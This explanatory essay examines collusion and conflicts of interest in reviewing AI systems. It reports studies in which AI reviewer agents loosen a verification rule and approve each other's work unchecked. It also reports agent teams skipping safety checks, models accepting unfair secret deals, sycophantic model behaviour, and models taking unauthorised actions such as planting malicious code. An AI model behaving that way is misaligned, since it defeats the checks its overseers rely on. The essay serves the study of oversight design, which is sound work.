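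The volume of documentation may not affect AI overseers the way it affects human ones. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) analysed 4,551 judgements by AI overseers on compliance tasks. Elaborate records of how the work was done didn't make the overseers miss errors, but they did make some of them reject correct work. AI reviewers can still be influenced. In the experiment by Smith and colleagues, persuasion and deception both raised approvals more than coercion did.

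### Overseers who benefit from the work

The person who oversees an AI agent is often the person it works for. As *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out, users have to pursue their own goals through the agent while judging whether each of its steps is safe.

Suppose an agent saves an engineer ten hours a week, and the company suspends any agent that its user reports for a serious fault. The engineer would lose those ten hours by reporting a fault. But the agent has offered nothing, because it does the work whatever the engineer reports. The company would suspend the agent after a bad report even if the agent had never tried to influence anyone, so the suspension is part of the baseline. The engineer has a conflict of interest, like a reviewer who owns shares in the developer.

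The company could remove that conflict without looking for a bribe or a threat, for example by lending the engineer another agent during a suspension.

An overseer who benefits from an AI system and misses a fault in its work may have missed it for another reason. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes 36 people overseeing AI agents, whose oversight failed even though they actively ran tests and inspected results. They never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. They were about equally confident on every task, though they found far more of the defects on some tasks than on others. Before blaming the benefit, an investigator should ask whether someone with nothing to gain would have caught the fault.

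### Two AI reviewers and a rule they cannot follow

The collusion model fits better when AI agents review each other, because each agent can give the other a favourable verdict. *Emergent collusion in long-horizon LLM agent interaction* (Shi, Zhang and Yang, 2026) introduces a game to study this.

Two agents, Alice and Bob, play ten episodes and remember the earlier ones. In each episode, both do a task of their own, such as deciding whether a short program has a bug. They then exchange messages, and each accepts or rejects the other's work. The rules allow an agent to accept only after reading the complete log of how the other did the task. But the logs run to thousands of characters and the messages can carry only about a thousand, so neither agent ever receives a complete log, and the rules require both to reject.

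The reward favours acceptance. Both agents earn 10 points when a verdict matches whether the work was correct. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *PROVE*, a later study of the same game, that the agents get about 87% of their tasks right. Accepting without the log therefore earns 8.7 points on average, while following the rule earns 1.3. This gap grows as the agents get better at their tasks.

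At first, the agents reject each other's work. After most rejections they learn that their verdict was wrong, and they begin to write private notes to themselves that loosen the rule. One agent wrote, "I shouldn't automatically reject when the raw log is missing", and then accepted. Once both agents have drawn this lesson, they approve each other's work without checking it.

Across ten models, this happened in 94% of the games. How often it happened within a game varied more. On ten sets of tasks that Luo and colleagues used for comparison, both agents accepted without the log in 14% of episodes for Google's Gemma 4 31B and 85% for Gemini 3.7 Flash. The rate was 82% for Claude Opus 4.6, even though it was the best at its own tasks.

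### Attempts to break up the pair

In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) investigated what would stop the agents once they had started. The study used OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Google's Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. Cahyono saved 15 histories for each model at the second episode in which both agents accepted without the log, then resumed all 45 with one thing changed at a time, so that every comparison started from the same past. The table shows how often both agents accepted without the log in the episodes that followed.

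| Change | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents not told | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Reward stops, agents told | 56% | 100% | 97% |
| Penalty of 10 points, unexplained | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| Penalty of 10 points, with an audit message | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| One agent replaced, reward continues | 33% | 79% | 49% |
| One agent replaced, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |
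| Both memories wiped, reward stops | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Stopping the reward did little to reduce collusion, even when the agents knew it had stopped. One Gemini agent wrote, "Now, with no rewards, I'm torn", and accepted anyway. Pairs that had never received a reward never colluded, so the agents needed the reward only to start colluding.

An unexplained 10-point penalty for accepting without the log had no significant effect on any model, even though it made rejecting the better choice. If the other agent is right 87% of the time, accepting without the log earns 8.7 points on average minus the penalty, or −1.3, while rejecting still earns 1.3. A message that named the violation sharply reduced collusion only in GPT-6-Luna.

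**Replacing one agent** meant wiping its memory and leaving its partner's intact. With no reward, the newcomer never accepted without the log, so the pair stopped colluding. But the partner still accepted without the log in 73% of its verdicts for GPT-6-Luna, 99% for DeepSeek and 56% for Gemini. With the reward still running, the newcomer learned to do the same. GPT-6-Luna pairs were colluding again within five episodes in 15 of 30 runs, compared with 2 of 15 when both agents were new. For Gemini, the figures were 13 of 15 and 4 of 15. DeepSeek pairs always returned to collusion, even when both agents were new. Collusion also came back in 69 of 90 runs in which the replacement was a different model.

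**Wiping both memories** with the reward switched off ended collusion in every history, but a partial wipe usually didn't. Cahyono removed the past messages, the private notes or the reasons for past verdicts, one at a time. Collusion continued in eight of the nine combinations of model and missing memory, all except GPT-6-Luna without its past messages.

**Letting the complete logs through** worked best. Cahyono lifted the limit on messages and planted faulty work for one agent to review. Agents with a history of collusion accepted it in 2 of 135 cases, and agents with no memory never did. An agent could now both follow the rule and earn the reward. In this game, better evidence was more effective than punishment, which requires someone to catch an offender first.

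These rates may overstate how persistent collusion is, because Cahyono kept only the pairs that began colluding within ten episodes. Persistence may also depend on the task. In a small trial with GPT-6-Luna on database searches, telling the agents that the reward had stopped cut collusion to 1 of 25 episodes.

### Training reviewers to wait for the evidence

A developer can't always widen the channel, so Luo and colleagues tried to change the agents. The obvious method is to train reviewers with an extra penalty for approving faulty work. But when the other agent is right 87% of the time, that penalty must exceed 11 times the reward for a correct verdict before rejection becomes the better choice, and the necessary penalty grows without limit as agents improve.

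Their method, PROVE, scores a verdict by the evidence behind it:

| | Accept | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

Without the log, a reviewer now always scores higher by rejecting than by accepting, however reliable the other agent is. A correct verdict with the log scores higher still, so the reviewer has no reason to reject everything or to pretend that a log never arrived. This avoids the problem in Khalil and colleagues' model, where paying supervisors for inconclusive checks tempted them to hide good evidence.

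Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, on 192 games and then tested it on ten new sets of tasks. The share of episodes in which both agents accepted without the log fell from 65% to 1%, while the share of tasks that the agents got right barely changed, from 87.0% to 86.5%. During the test, the agents still saw the original feedback that most of their rejections were wrong, but they seldom acted on it.

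The training also held up when the partner was untrained. A trained agent paired with an untrained one accepted without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 72.5% when both were untrained. When the messages were long enough to carry a complete log and one arrived, trained agents accepted 92% of the time, the same as before.

They were less strict in that easier setting, where they still accepted work without an exact copy of the log in about a third of their verdicts. In most of those cases, the log was in a different format or nearly complete.

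PROVE needs a check, outside the agents' control, that the required evidence has arrived. This suits a rule such as "approve the code only after the tests pass". Luo and colleagues say PROVE doesn't cover rules whose evidence takes judgement to assess, and much of a safety review relies on such evidence.

### Checks that lapse without a deal

AI agents can also stop checking when no agent gains from another's silence. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of one manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. In one task, the agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose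 how to balance them.

Teams usually chose worse than single agents. With Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, the team's program caught 59 percentage points less of the sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7, but only 1 point for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. Mythos Preview had the smallest gap on a second task, recommending news articles, so more capable models didn't always have larger gaps.

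Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to *diffusion of responsibility*, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. The programmers finished their own parts but ran the whole program on real data less often. When they noticed harm to patients, they were less likely to try to fix it. Differences in testing, discovery and attempted repairs accounted statistically for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but for much less on the news task.

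The remedies for the peer-verification game would not address the cause of this failure, although the two look alike from outside. In both cases, the work goes through without a proper check. But here there was no reward for approval that could be removed, and wiping the agents' memories would do nothing because they had no earlier projects to remember.

Adding reviewers didn't reliably help either, even when they were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to make one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with authority to change any part of it, and to have the manager write down the safety requirements at the start. Srinivasan and colleagues tested only Anthropic's models, so teams built on other models may respond differently.

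### Whether "collusion" is the right word

Some AI agents make explicit deals. In *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents*, Zeng and Rudzicz (2026) offered players in four-player games a secret advantage, either a private channel or strategic hints to share with one partner. The players were told that the advantage was unfair to the others, and it took effect only if both partners agreed. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the offers. The other two refused every offer, but when they weren't told about the unfairness, they accepted 49% to 100% of offers, depending on the model and the advantage offered. Agents that accepted after being told of the unfairness knew what they were agreeing to, though the deals disadvantaged rival players rather than a principal.

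The peer-verification game is less clear-cut. In 9 of Cahyono's 45 histories, the agents stated an agreement, as when a Gemini agent proposed, "let's agree to accept if our conclusions seem reasonable". In the other 36, the agents stated no agreement and seem to have loosened the rule privately.

The lack of a stated agreement doesn't rule out collusion, since a developer that renews only lenient reviewers' contracts is also rewarding them without saying so. But that reward comes from the party under review, while in the game it comes from the scoring system the principal set up. Each verdict counts toward both agents' scores, so both gain from mutual approval, but Alice would do better by accepting even if Bob rejected everything.

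The agents also seem to accept each other's work more out of habit than as a trade. After one agent was replaced by a newcomer that always rejected its partner's work, and the reward stopped, the partner kept accepting the newcomer's work. In a separate test on GPT-6-Luna, an auditor asked agents whether they had received the complete log, and warned that their partner would lose 10 points if they said no. Colluding agents answered truthfully all 60 times. Cahyono concludes that the agents had come to believe that a summary was enough evidence. Luo and colleagues likewise say that the process doesn't require an intent to deceive.

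Before training, about one in ten of the Qwen agents' verdicts approved faulty work. By the strict definition, most of these pairs had no side deal. "Collusion" describes the result fairly well, since both agents gain and the principal loses a check it was relying on, but it is misleading about the cause because it suggests a bargain that the principal could break by separating the partners.

Cahyono's replacement test is a practical way to tell the two apart. An investigator can pair a suspect reviewer with a partner that never returns the favour, and remove any reward for approval. If the reviewer soon stops approving unchecked work, it was probably trading favours. Simple pricing programs similarly stop colluding when they meet a new rival. If the reviewer keeps approving unchecked work, as DeepSeek did in 99% of its verdicts, the principal should look at what its own rules and rewards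 have taught the reviewer.

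## When developers and reviewers both gain from approval

Two AI agents can approve each other's work without any bargain, because the scoring system rewards them both. People who review AI models before release can be in a similar position. A safety researcher who owns shares in the company gains if a new model sells well, and so do the managers who want to release it. This becomes collusion if the developer makes any of the reviewer's gains depend on the verdict.

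### Who reviews a release

A model's first reviewers are the developer's own staff. When Anthropic prepared Claude Opus 4.6 for release in February 2026, three teams tested it for dangerous capabilities and wrote a report, which a fourth team criticised. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decided which safeguards the model needed. Anthropic also used Opus 4.6, under time pressure, to fix faults in the software that was testing it. The company thought the risk was small in this case, but acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such work to influence its own assessment.

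OpenAI introduced an alignment evaluation for GPT-6 Astra and similar models. It tests whether a model behaves as intended and can block its use even inside the company. OpenAI's head of preparedness sets risk thresholds, and the work of that role feeds directly into release decisions. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that the company was offering $550,000 a year plus equity for the job.

Equity can be worth a great deal. OpenAI let employees sell about $6.6 billion of shares in October 2025, according to MediaPost. By August 2026, both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing for expected stock-market listings, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

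A board committee may oversee the staff. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, for example, belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that oversees the company. The foundation owns a large stake in the company, so it too benefits when a product succeeds.

Developers bring in outside testers as well. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes organisations that run their own tests on early versions of a model, others that check OpenAI's methods, and experts who try the model on problems from their own field. OpenAI offers all of them compensation, in money or free use of its models, though some decline. OpenAI says no compensation depends on the results. Testers sign confidentiality agreements and need OpenAI's approval for what they publish.

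In November 2026, OpenAI agreed to let some outside evaluators work inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo is sending six people for four months, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive.

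Government institutes also test some models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation had one week with Opus 4.6. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes the policy analyst Peter Wildeford's complaint that outside testers got no time for meaningful tests. Such institutes can still report problems. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) says the UK's AI Security Institute documented 19 actions that Anthropic and OpenAI models took without permission during cybersecurity tests. In some cases, models tried to create fake online identities or put malicious code into a public software project.

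The table lists what each group might gain if a model is approved. Listing a gain does not mean that anyone has traded it for a verdict.

| Reviewer | Possible gain from approval | Does the developer control it? |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety staff | Higher share price, promotion, new grants of shares | Promotion and grants, yes; share price, only partly |
| Board committee | Higher value of the foundation's stake | Only partly |
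| Outside testers | More contracts, free use of models, deeper access, joint research, jobs | Yes |
| Government institutes | Early access, later jobs for their staff | Yes, unless the law guarantees access |

### Deals, reciprocity and common interest

In an **explicit deal**, the developer promises something in return for approval and the reviewer accepts. An investigator could prove it with a message, a witness or a contract that pays more for a pass than for a fail. A publicly announced bonus for approval would be very bad policy, but it would not be a side deal.

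**Unspoken reciprocity**, as when a developer renews only lenient reviewers' contracts, leaves no such document, so the evidence is usually a pattern. Suppose 10 of a developer's testers wrote favourable reports and 10 wrote critical ones, and the developer rehired nine of the favourable testers but only three of the critical ones. If the verdicts did not affect rehiring, a gap this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time.

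Even that pattern would not be conclusive, because the critical testers may have done worse work. An investigator would have to compare testers of similar quality and find out whether they knew that leniency was rewarded.

Patterns are of little use with only four evaluators, as in OpenAI's pilot. Suppose two evaluators wrote favourable reports, two wrote critical ones, and the company kept only the favourable pair. A company choosing two evaluators at random would keep that pair one time in six. The company's reasons for each decision would be better evidence. Transluce has promised to publish which access it requested and which requests OpenAI refused, so there will be at least a partial record of OpenAI's decisions.

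A **common interest** involves no exchange, as with the reviewer who happened to own shares in the developer. Shares that a safety researcher receives as pay usually count as a common interest too, because they rise by the same percentage for strict reviewers as for lenient ones. An investigator would test for an exchange by checking whether strict reviewers received the same promotions and new share grants as lenient ones. If strict reviewers consistently received less, the case would look more like reciprocity.

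Only explicit deals and unspoken reciprocity are collusion. There is no evidence of either in the decisions described below.

### Testers' doubts about GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a leading model in ChatGPT, that flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The company began withdrawing it three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

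Most of the evidence favoured release. Automated tests looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. No test before release specifically measured sycophancy, although staff had been discussing the risk for some time. Some of the expert testers who tried the model by hand said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose to rely on the test and trial results over these impressions, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

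These testers reported their doubts, so they were not colluding with anyone. The decision-makers had the warning but gave more weight to the opinions of users, whom the update was flattering. OpenAI had also trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so users' approval shaped the model's behaviour and then served as evidence that the behaviour was good.

The decision-makers presumably wanted to release a version that users liked, so they had an interest in approving it. That interest alone does not show that anyone rewarded anyone else. The account comes from OpenAI, and a company might leave out a side deal, but OpenAI volunteered the embarrassing fact that it had overruled its testers.

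The testers also had little power. OpenAI used its tests for problems such as deception mainly to track progress and rarely to stop a launch. After the withdrawal, it promised that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when they were based on testers' impressions and the other measurements looked good.

### Sixteen employees and a threshold

Staff opinion carried much more weight in February 2026, when Anthropic had to decide whether Opus 4.6 could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company, a threshold in its safety policy. Opus 4.6 had done so well on the automated tests that they could no longer rule this out, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its technical staff.

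The survey asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months if it had better tools. Eleven people thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the more worrying answers, several of whom had given other survey answers that seemed inconsistent with these. It concluded that each of the five had either meant a different threshold or become more doubtful about the model on reflection. The published result was that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

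METR, a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, examined this reasoning for Anthropic. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* lists several problems:

- One of the five never directly said that the model fell short of the threshold, so "none of the 16" was inaccurate. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.
- The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Sixteen people who each saw a 40% chance would have produced a unanimous result.
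- The table containing the key question asked about capabilities "that we don't expect to see", which may have nudged people towards saying that the model lacked them.
- Anthropic questioned only the people whose answers suggested a higher risk. METR saw summaries of these conversations and found no sign of strong pressure, but it notes that people may give more reassuring answers in conversation than in a survey.

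The one-sided follow-up has another drawback. If all five people had misunderstood the question or changed their minds, the question was probably difficult. Some of the other 11 may have misunderstood it too, and their mistakes could have made the model look less capable than it was.

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, an AI policy researcher whom Mowshowitz quotes, saw "clear potential for groupthink and professional/social pressure" in the survey. But groupthink can occur without any exchange of favors. The respondents worked for Anthropic, which would benefit from the ruling, and many probably owned shares in it. They therefore had a common interest with the company, but there is no evidence that it rewarded anyone for a reassuring answer.

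Anthropic also had little to gain from the ruling. If Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, the company would have needed to apply a security standard that it already applied to the model, and to make a written case that it had dealt with the risks of the model pursuing its own goals. Anthropic chose to prepare a sabotage risk report to meet the second requirement anyway. The staff therefore had only a weak motive to slant their answers.

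METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low. But it considered the evidence in Anthropic's report inadequate, and based its view largely on its own measurements and on months of public use without a credible report of such automation. So the conclusion was probably right, but the survey was weak evidence for it.

Anthropic surveyed its staff again before releasing details of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. According to *Section 2*, a set of notes on that model's evaluations, one of 18 people thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months' work on its tools. Those answers are harder to read as groupthink because several employees disagreed with the majority.

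### Evaluators who depend on developers

Outside evaluators don't usually own shares in the company they assess, but they do need money and access, and a developer can supply both.

The best-known dispute about money concerned FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems built by the research group Epoch AI. In December 2024, OpenAI announced a record score on it for its o3 model. It then emerged that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch AI said that its contract had prevented it from disclosing this earlier, and that it should have negotiated harder for the right to do so. Hidden funding is a good reason to look for a side deal. But this would be collusion only if Epoch AI had received something in return for making OpenAI's model look better than it was, and the disclosure did not show that.

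An evaluator can avoid part of the problem by refusing payment. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that neither the organisation nor its staff will take money from OpenAI for the six-week pilot. OpenAI will pay for computing and provide equipment and office space.

Transluce still depends on OpenAI for access. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more information. The two also plan a fuller assessment in early 2027, with broader access, but have not settled the details. An evaluator that hopes for a follow-up has a reason to be gentle in its first report, whether or not it is paid.

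The terms give Transluce some protection. It can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, which will also receive the unredacted report. The public will see less, because OpenAI can request the removal of confidential information and Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes similar terms for Apollo. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential material, but not findings simply because they are unfavourable. Apollo has a different interest in the outcome, since it previously worked with OpenAI on testing methods meant to stop models from scheming against their developers. Finding that OpenAI's models were scheming might reflect badly on that work, which would give Apollo and OpenAI a common interest in a favourable result without any exchange between them.

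Goodfire, which studies what happens inside models, is the closest of the four to an ordinary contractor. It will publish some of its findings, but its assessments are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, an arrangement Mowshowitz compares to contract work. He also relays a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The prospect of a sale that large could influence an evaluator far more than a fee, but the reported refusal makes it less likely that Goodfire is softening its findings in the hope of a sale.

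METR's review of the Opus 4.6 survey is a useful test of how much such dependence matters. Anthropic had the right to veto publication, but METR published its criticisms and Anthropic removed nothing. Anthropic had also let METR say publicly throughout the process that a review was under way, so people might have noticed if none had appeared. A veto is more dangerous when outsiders don't know about the review. METR wants future agreements to let the developer remove only sensitive information.

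#### A comparison with credit ratings

Credit rating agencies face a similar conflict on a larger scale. An agency such as Moody's judges how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Investors are the principal, the agency is the supervisor and the borrower is the supervised party. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies gave their highest rating to many mortgage-backed securities that later lost much of their value. Critics blamed the agencies' wish to keep their customers, although the agencies had also relied on poor models of the housing market.

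Ratings can be too generous even when every agency is honest and no borrower has paid an agency to inflate a rating. Suppose each agency is equally likely to rate a bond one step too high or one step too low. A borrower who picks an agency at random gets an accurate rating on average. If the borrower can instead see three independent ratings and publish only the best, the published rating is too low only when all three are too low, which happens one time in eight. On average, the published rating is then three quarters of a step too high.

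A developer that could choose among several finished safety assessments would benefit in the same way. There is no sign that OpenAI did this in the pilot, since it announced the four evaluators before they had found anything. Ratings are also a rating agency's main business, whereas Transluce is a non-profit that is taking no fee. But a rating agency has thousands of possible customers. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, so an evaluator that loses access to one of them loses a large part of what it exists to study.

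### The model that OpenAI shelved

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). It had planned to launch the model in October in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Researchers had raised concerns during internal testing, and the safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards (The News International, 2026, *OpenAI cancels new AI model after troubling behaviour in safety tests*). Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do.

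A shared interest in approval doesn't guarantee approval. The company was weeks from launching a new product and was preparing to sell shares to the public, so the people involved had much to gain from a release. Yet the model's reviewers raised concerns, and the company acted on them. OpenAI acknowledges in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, that its stricter requirements are slowing releases.

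The reviewers may simply have put safety ahead of money. But shelving the model may also have been in the shareholders' interest. Earlier in 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and held back certain larger training runs for longer. Another incident just before a stock-market listing could have cost the company far more than a delay would have.

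Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose a reviewer owns shares worth $1 million. If a release goes well, they gain 5%, or $50,000. If it goes badly, they lose 20%, or $200,000. If *q* is the chance that it goes badly, the reviewer expects to gain from a release only if

(1 − *q*) × 50,000 > *q* × 200,000

This is true when *q* is below 20%. A reviewer who cared only about money would approve a model with a 10% chance of going badly but reject one with a 30% chance.

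The public may have a much lower limit, because a bad release can harm people who own no shares and the company may not have to compensate them. Suppose the public would accept at most a 5% chance of a release going badly. The reviewer and the public would then both reject a model with a 30% chance and approve one with a 2% chance. They would disagree about any model between 5% and 20%, and the reviewer's shares could distort the verdict in that range.

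The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra is therefore weak evidence of how reviewers treat borderline models. Even a purely self-interested reviewer would have rejected the model if it was bad enough to threaten the company's own interests. The decision is much stronger evidence that the reviewers resisted their financial interest if the model was a borderline case. The public information doesn't settle which it was. Andrea Baronchelli, a professor at City St George's, University of London, observes in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* that that information does not show how likely the model was to cause harm.

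The contrast with GPT-4o suggests that the review process matters as well as the reviewers' interests. In 2025, OpenAI's testers could express unease, but no firm rule required the company to stop. By the time of GPT-6.1 Astra, the company had alignment tests that could block a model. Reviewers probably find it easier to refuse approval when a model has failed a test that everyone accepted beforehand, since they no longer have to justify delaying a launch with only a personal impression.

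OpenAI still set the standard and decided whether the model had met it. Fazl Barez of the University of Oxford welcomed the decision in the same collection of reactions, but argued that such choices shouldn't depend only on a company's voluntary process. Barez also warned that training a model to do better on the tests it failed may not fix the underlying problem. That warning applies to GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November. If it passed tests that its predecessor had failed, outsiders would need to know whether it also improved in situations that OpenAI didn't test.

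A better way to measure the effect of a shared interest would be to give the same evidence to reviewers who have a stake in the company and to reviewers who don't. METR's review of Opus 4.6 came close to this. Anthropic thought its evidence was sufficient to call the risk very low, while METR, working from much of the same material, thought it wasn't. The disagreement may be partly due to Anthropic's interest in the answer, but METR had also run studies that made it distrust surveys of this kind. A developer would have to repeat the comparison over many releases, with reviewers of similar expertise, to separate the two explanations.

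## When a developer puts pressure on its reviewers

A reviewer who owns no shares in a developer may still approve a faulty system if the developer can hurt them for refusing. In the standard extortion model, only the inspector makes threats. In a newer model, either side can make threats, and an inspector who is weaker than the party they inspect is no use to the principal.

### Side deals backed by a threat

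In the usual model of collusion, a party that refuses a side deal is no worse off than if the deal had never been offered, because both parties then report to the principal as they would have done anyway. They therefore make only those deals from which both gain.

In Mookherjee and Tsumagari's (2023) model, from *Regulatory mechanism design with extortionary collusion*, a side deal also fixes what each party will tell the principal if the other refuses. For example, the supervised party might commit to a statement that costs the supervisor money. The supervisor then has to compare the deal with the best payoff they can get if the threat is carried out, which may be well below the baseline.

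Suppose a board pays a reviewer and a developer 50 each when both report honestly, and no false report would bring the pair more than 100 in total. They can't both gain from a lie, so they have no reason for ordinary collusion. But suppose the board also asks the developer for its own account of the system, and fines the reviewer 30 if the two accounts disagree. The developer can then threaten to contradict the reviewer. If the reviewer believes the threat, it expects only 20 after refusing a deal, so the developer can demand up to 30 for telling the truth.

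The fine was meant to keep the reviewer honest, but it also gave the developer a way to threaten the reviewer. Mookherjee and Tsumagari's remedy is to let the supervisor send one extra message that guarantees a payment, whatever the supervised party says. If the reviewer in the example could always collect 45 by sending that message, the developer could extract no more than 5, and the reviewer would still prefer to report honestly for 50.

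With this addition, Mookherjee and Tsumagari prove that a contract giving the parties no reason to collude or extort can achieve anything the principal could achieve by tolerating either. In Khalil and colleagues' model, by contrast, allowing some collusion could be cheaper than preventing it.

### Why a weaker supervisor adds nothing

In ordinary collusion, bargaining power affects only how the two parties split their gain, so a principal can stop the deal by removing the gain, whichever party is stronger. When threats are possible, the stronger party can profit even if there is no gain to split, so the principal has to consider which party is stronger.

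Mookherjee and Tsumagari study a principal who buys from a supplier. Only the supplier knows its exact costs, but a supervisor gets a rough signal of them, which the supplier also sees. If the supplier has at least as much bargaining power as the supervisor, the principal does no better with a supervisor than without one.

As a simplified example, suppose a public agency pays a contractor 100 for a high-cost job and 80 for a low-cost one, and sends an inspector to find out which it is. A contractor who can threaten the inspector will keep the inspector's earnings at a fixed minimum and have them report "high" every time. The agency could offer the inspector 20 for each "low" report, but the contractor would use the same threat to take that 20. The agency therefore pays 100 whatever the inspector finds. Mookherjee and Tsumagari call such a supervisor a "rubberstamp".

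The result changes when the supervisor is stronger. The supervisor doesn't know the supplier's exact costs and so can't tell how much to demand, which makes the pair less efficient at cheating the principal. Mookherjee and Tsumagari compare this to "sand in the wheels of corruption" and construct an example in which a stronger supervisor is worth hiring. In an earlier version of the paper, however, they found that such a supervisor's value to the principal falls as the supervisor becomes more dominant, because a powerful supervisor can extort the supplier.

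| | Ordinary collusion | Extortionary collusion |
|---|---|---|
| What happens after a refusal | Both parties report as if there had been no deal | The other party carries out its threat |
| Who gains from the deal | Both | Perhaps only the stronger party |
| Does bargaining power matter to the principal? | No | Yes |
| Can a weaker supervisor be worth hiring? | Yes | No |

The model also explains why auditors report more honestly when the companies they audit no longer choose them, which theories of ordinary collusion could not do.

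The rubber-stamp result depends on the kind of evidence the supervisor has. In Khalil and colleagues' model, a well-informed supervisor is still worth hiring even if the worker has all the bargaining power. One difference is that their supervisor can't forge evidence without the worker's help, whereas Mookherjee and Tsumagari's can report anything. This suggests that a weak reviewer is more likely to become a rubber stamp when the verdict rests on judgement than on test logs that others can check.

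### How closely a developer fits the model

Mookherjee and Tsumagari assume that threats are binding. They don't explain why a party would carry out a threat after it has failed, but they have in mind a close-knit industry where the same firms deal with each other repeatedly and want a reputation for keeping their word.

The review of frontier AI models is quite similar, since evaluators repeatedly deal with the same few developers. The developer also knows its system better than the reviewer, and it often sees the findings before anyone else, much as the supplier sees the supervisor's signal.

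The supplier in the model threatens to say something that reduces the supervisor's pay from the principal, whereas a developer would be more likely to threaten to drop the tester or withdraw access. A guaranteed payment from the board would not protect a tester who mainly wants access to the next AI model, so the board would have to guarantee access too.

A developer's threat to replace a strict tester might be believable even without a binding commitment. Many threats are hard to believe because carrying them out would hurt the person who made them, but a self-interested developer would want to switch to a more lenient tester anyway. Publicity might stop the developer, because if everyone knows who the testers are, people will ask why one of them has gone.

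The model's prediction can also fail because a developer chooses not to use its power. METR criticised Anthropic's staff survey even though Anthropic could have vetoed publication or declined to work with METR again. This shows that a reviewer with less power than the developer can still criticise its work, though one case doesn't show that reviewers are generally safe from retaliation.

### Boeing employees who worked for the regulator

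The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers carry out some of its inspections and approvals. More than 1,000 Boeing employees have done this work. They are supposed to represent the FAA, but Boeing pays them. The FAA is the principal, these employees are the supervisors, and Boeing is the supervised party. An AI developer's safety staff are in a similar position when a board or the public relies on their verdict.

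In November 2016, while the FAA was assessing the 737 MAX, Boeing surveyed these employees. A whistleblower later gave the results to Congress. According to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*, 39% of respondents believed they had experienced undue pressure, and four in five of that group had experienced it more than once.

The survey doesn't show that 39% of respondents had received a threat. Respondents also complained of heavy workloads, tight schedules and confusion between their two roles, all of which can occur without anyone threatening to harm a reviewer over a verdict. An engineer who approves a part too quickly because 20 more are waiting has made an error under strain, while one who approves it because a manager will otherwise replace them has given in to intimidation.

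Later investigations found clearer evidence of threats. The FAA (2020) alleged that Boeing managers at a South Carolina plant had put undue pressure on these employees or interfered with their work. According to Claims Journal (2020), managers harassed people to make them inspect faster and threatened to replace workers. Boeing also allegedly refused to interview a "highly qualified manager" for a promotion after the manager reported undue pressure. The FAA (2021) announced that Boeing had agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle this case and a related one.

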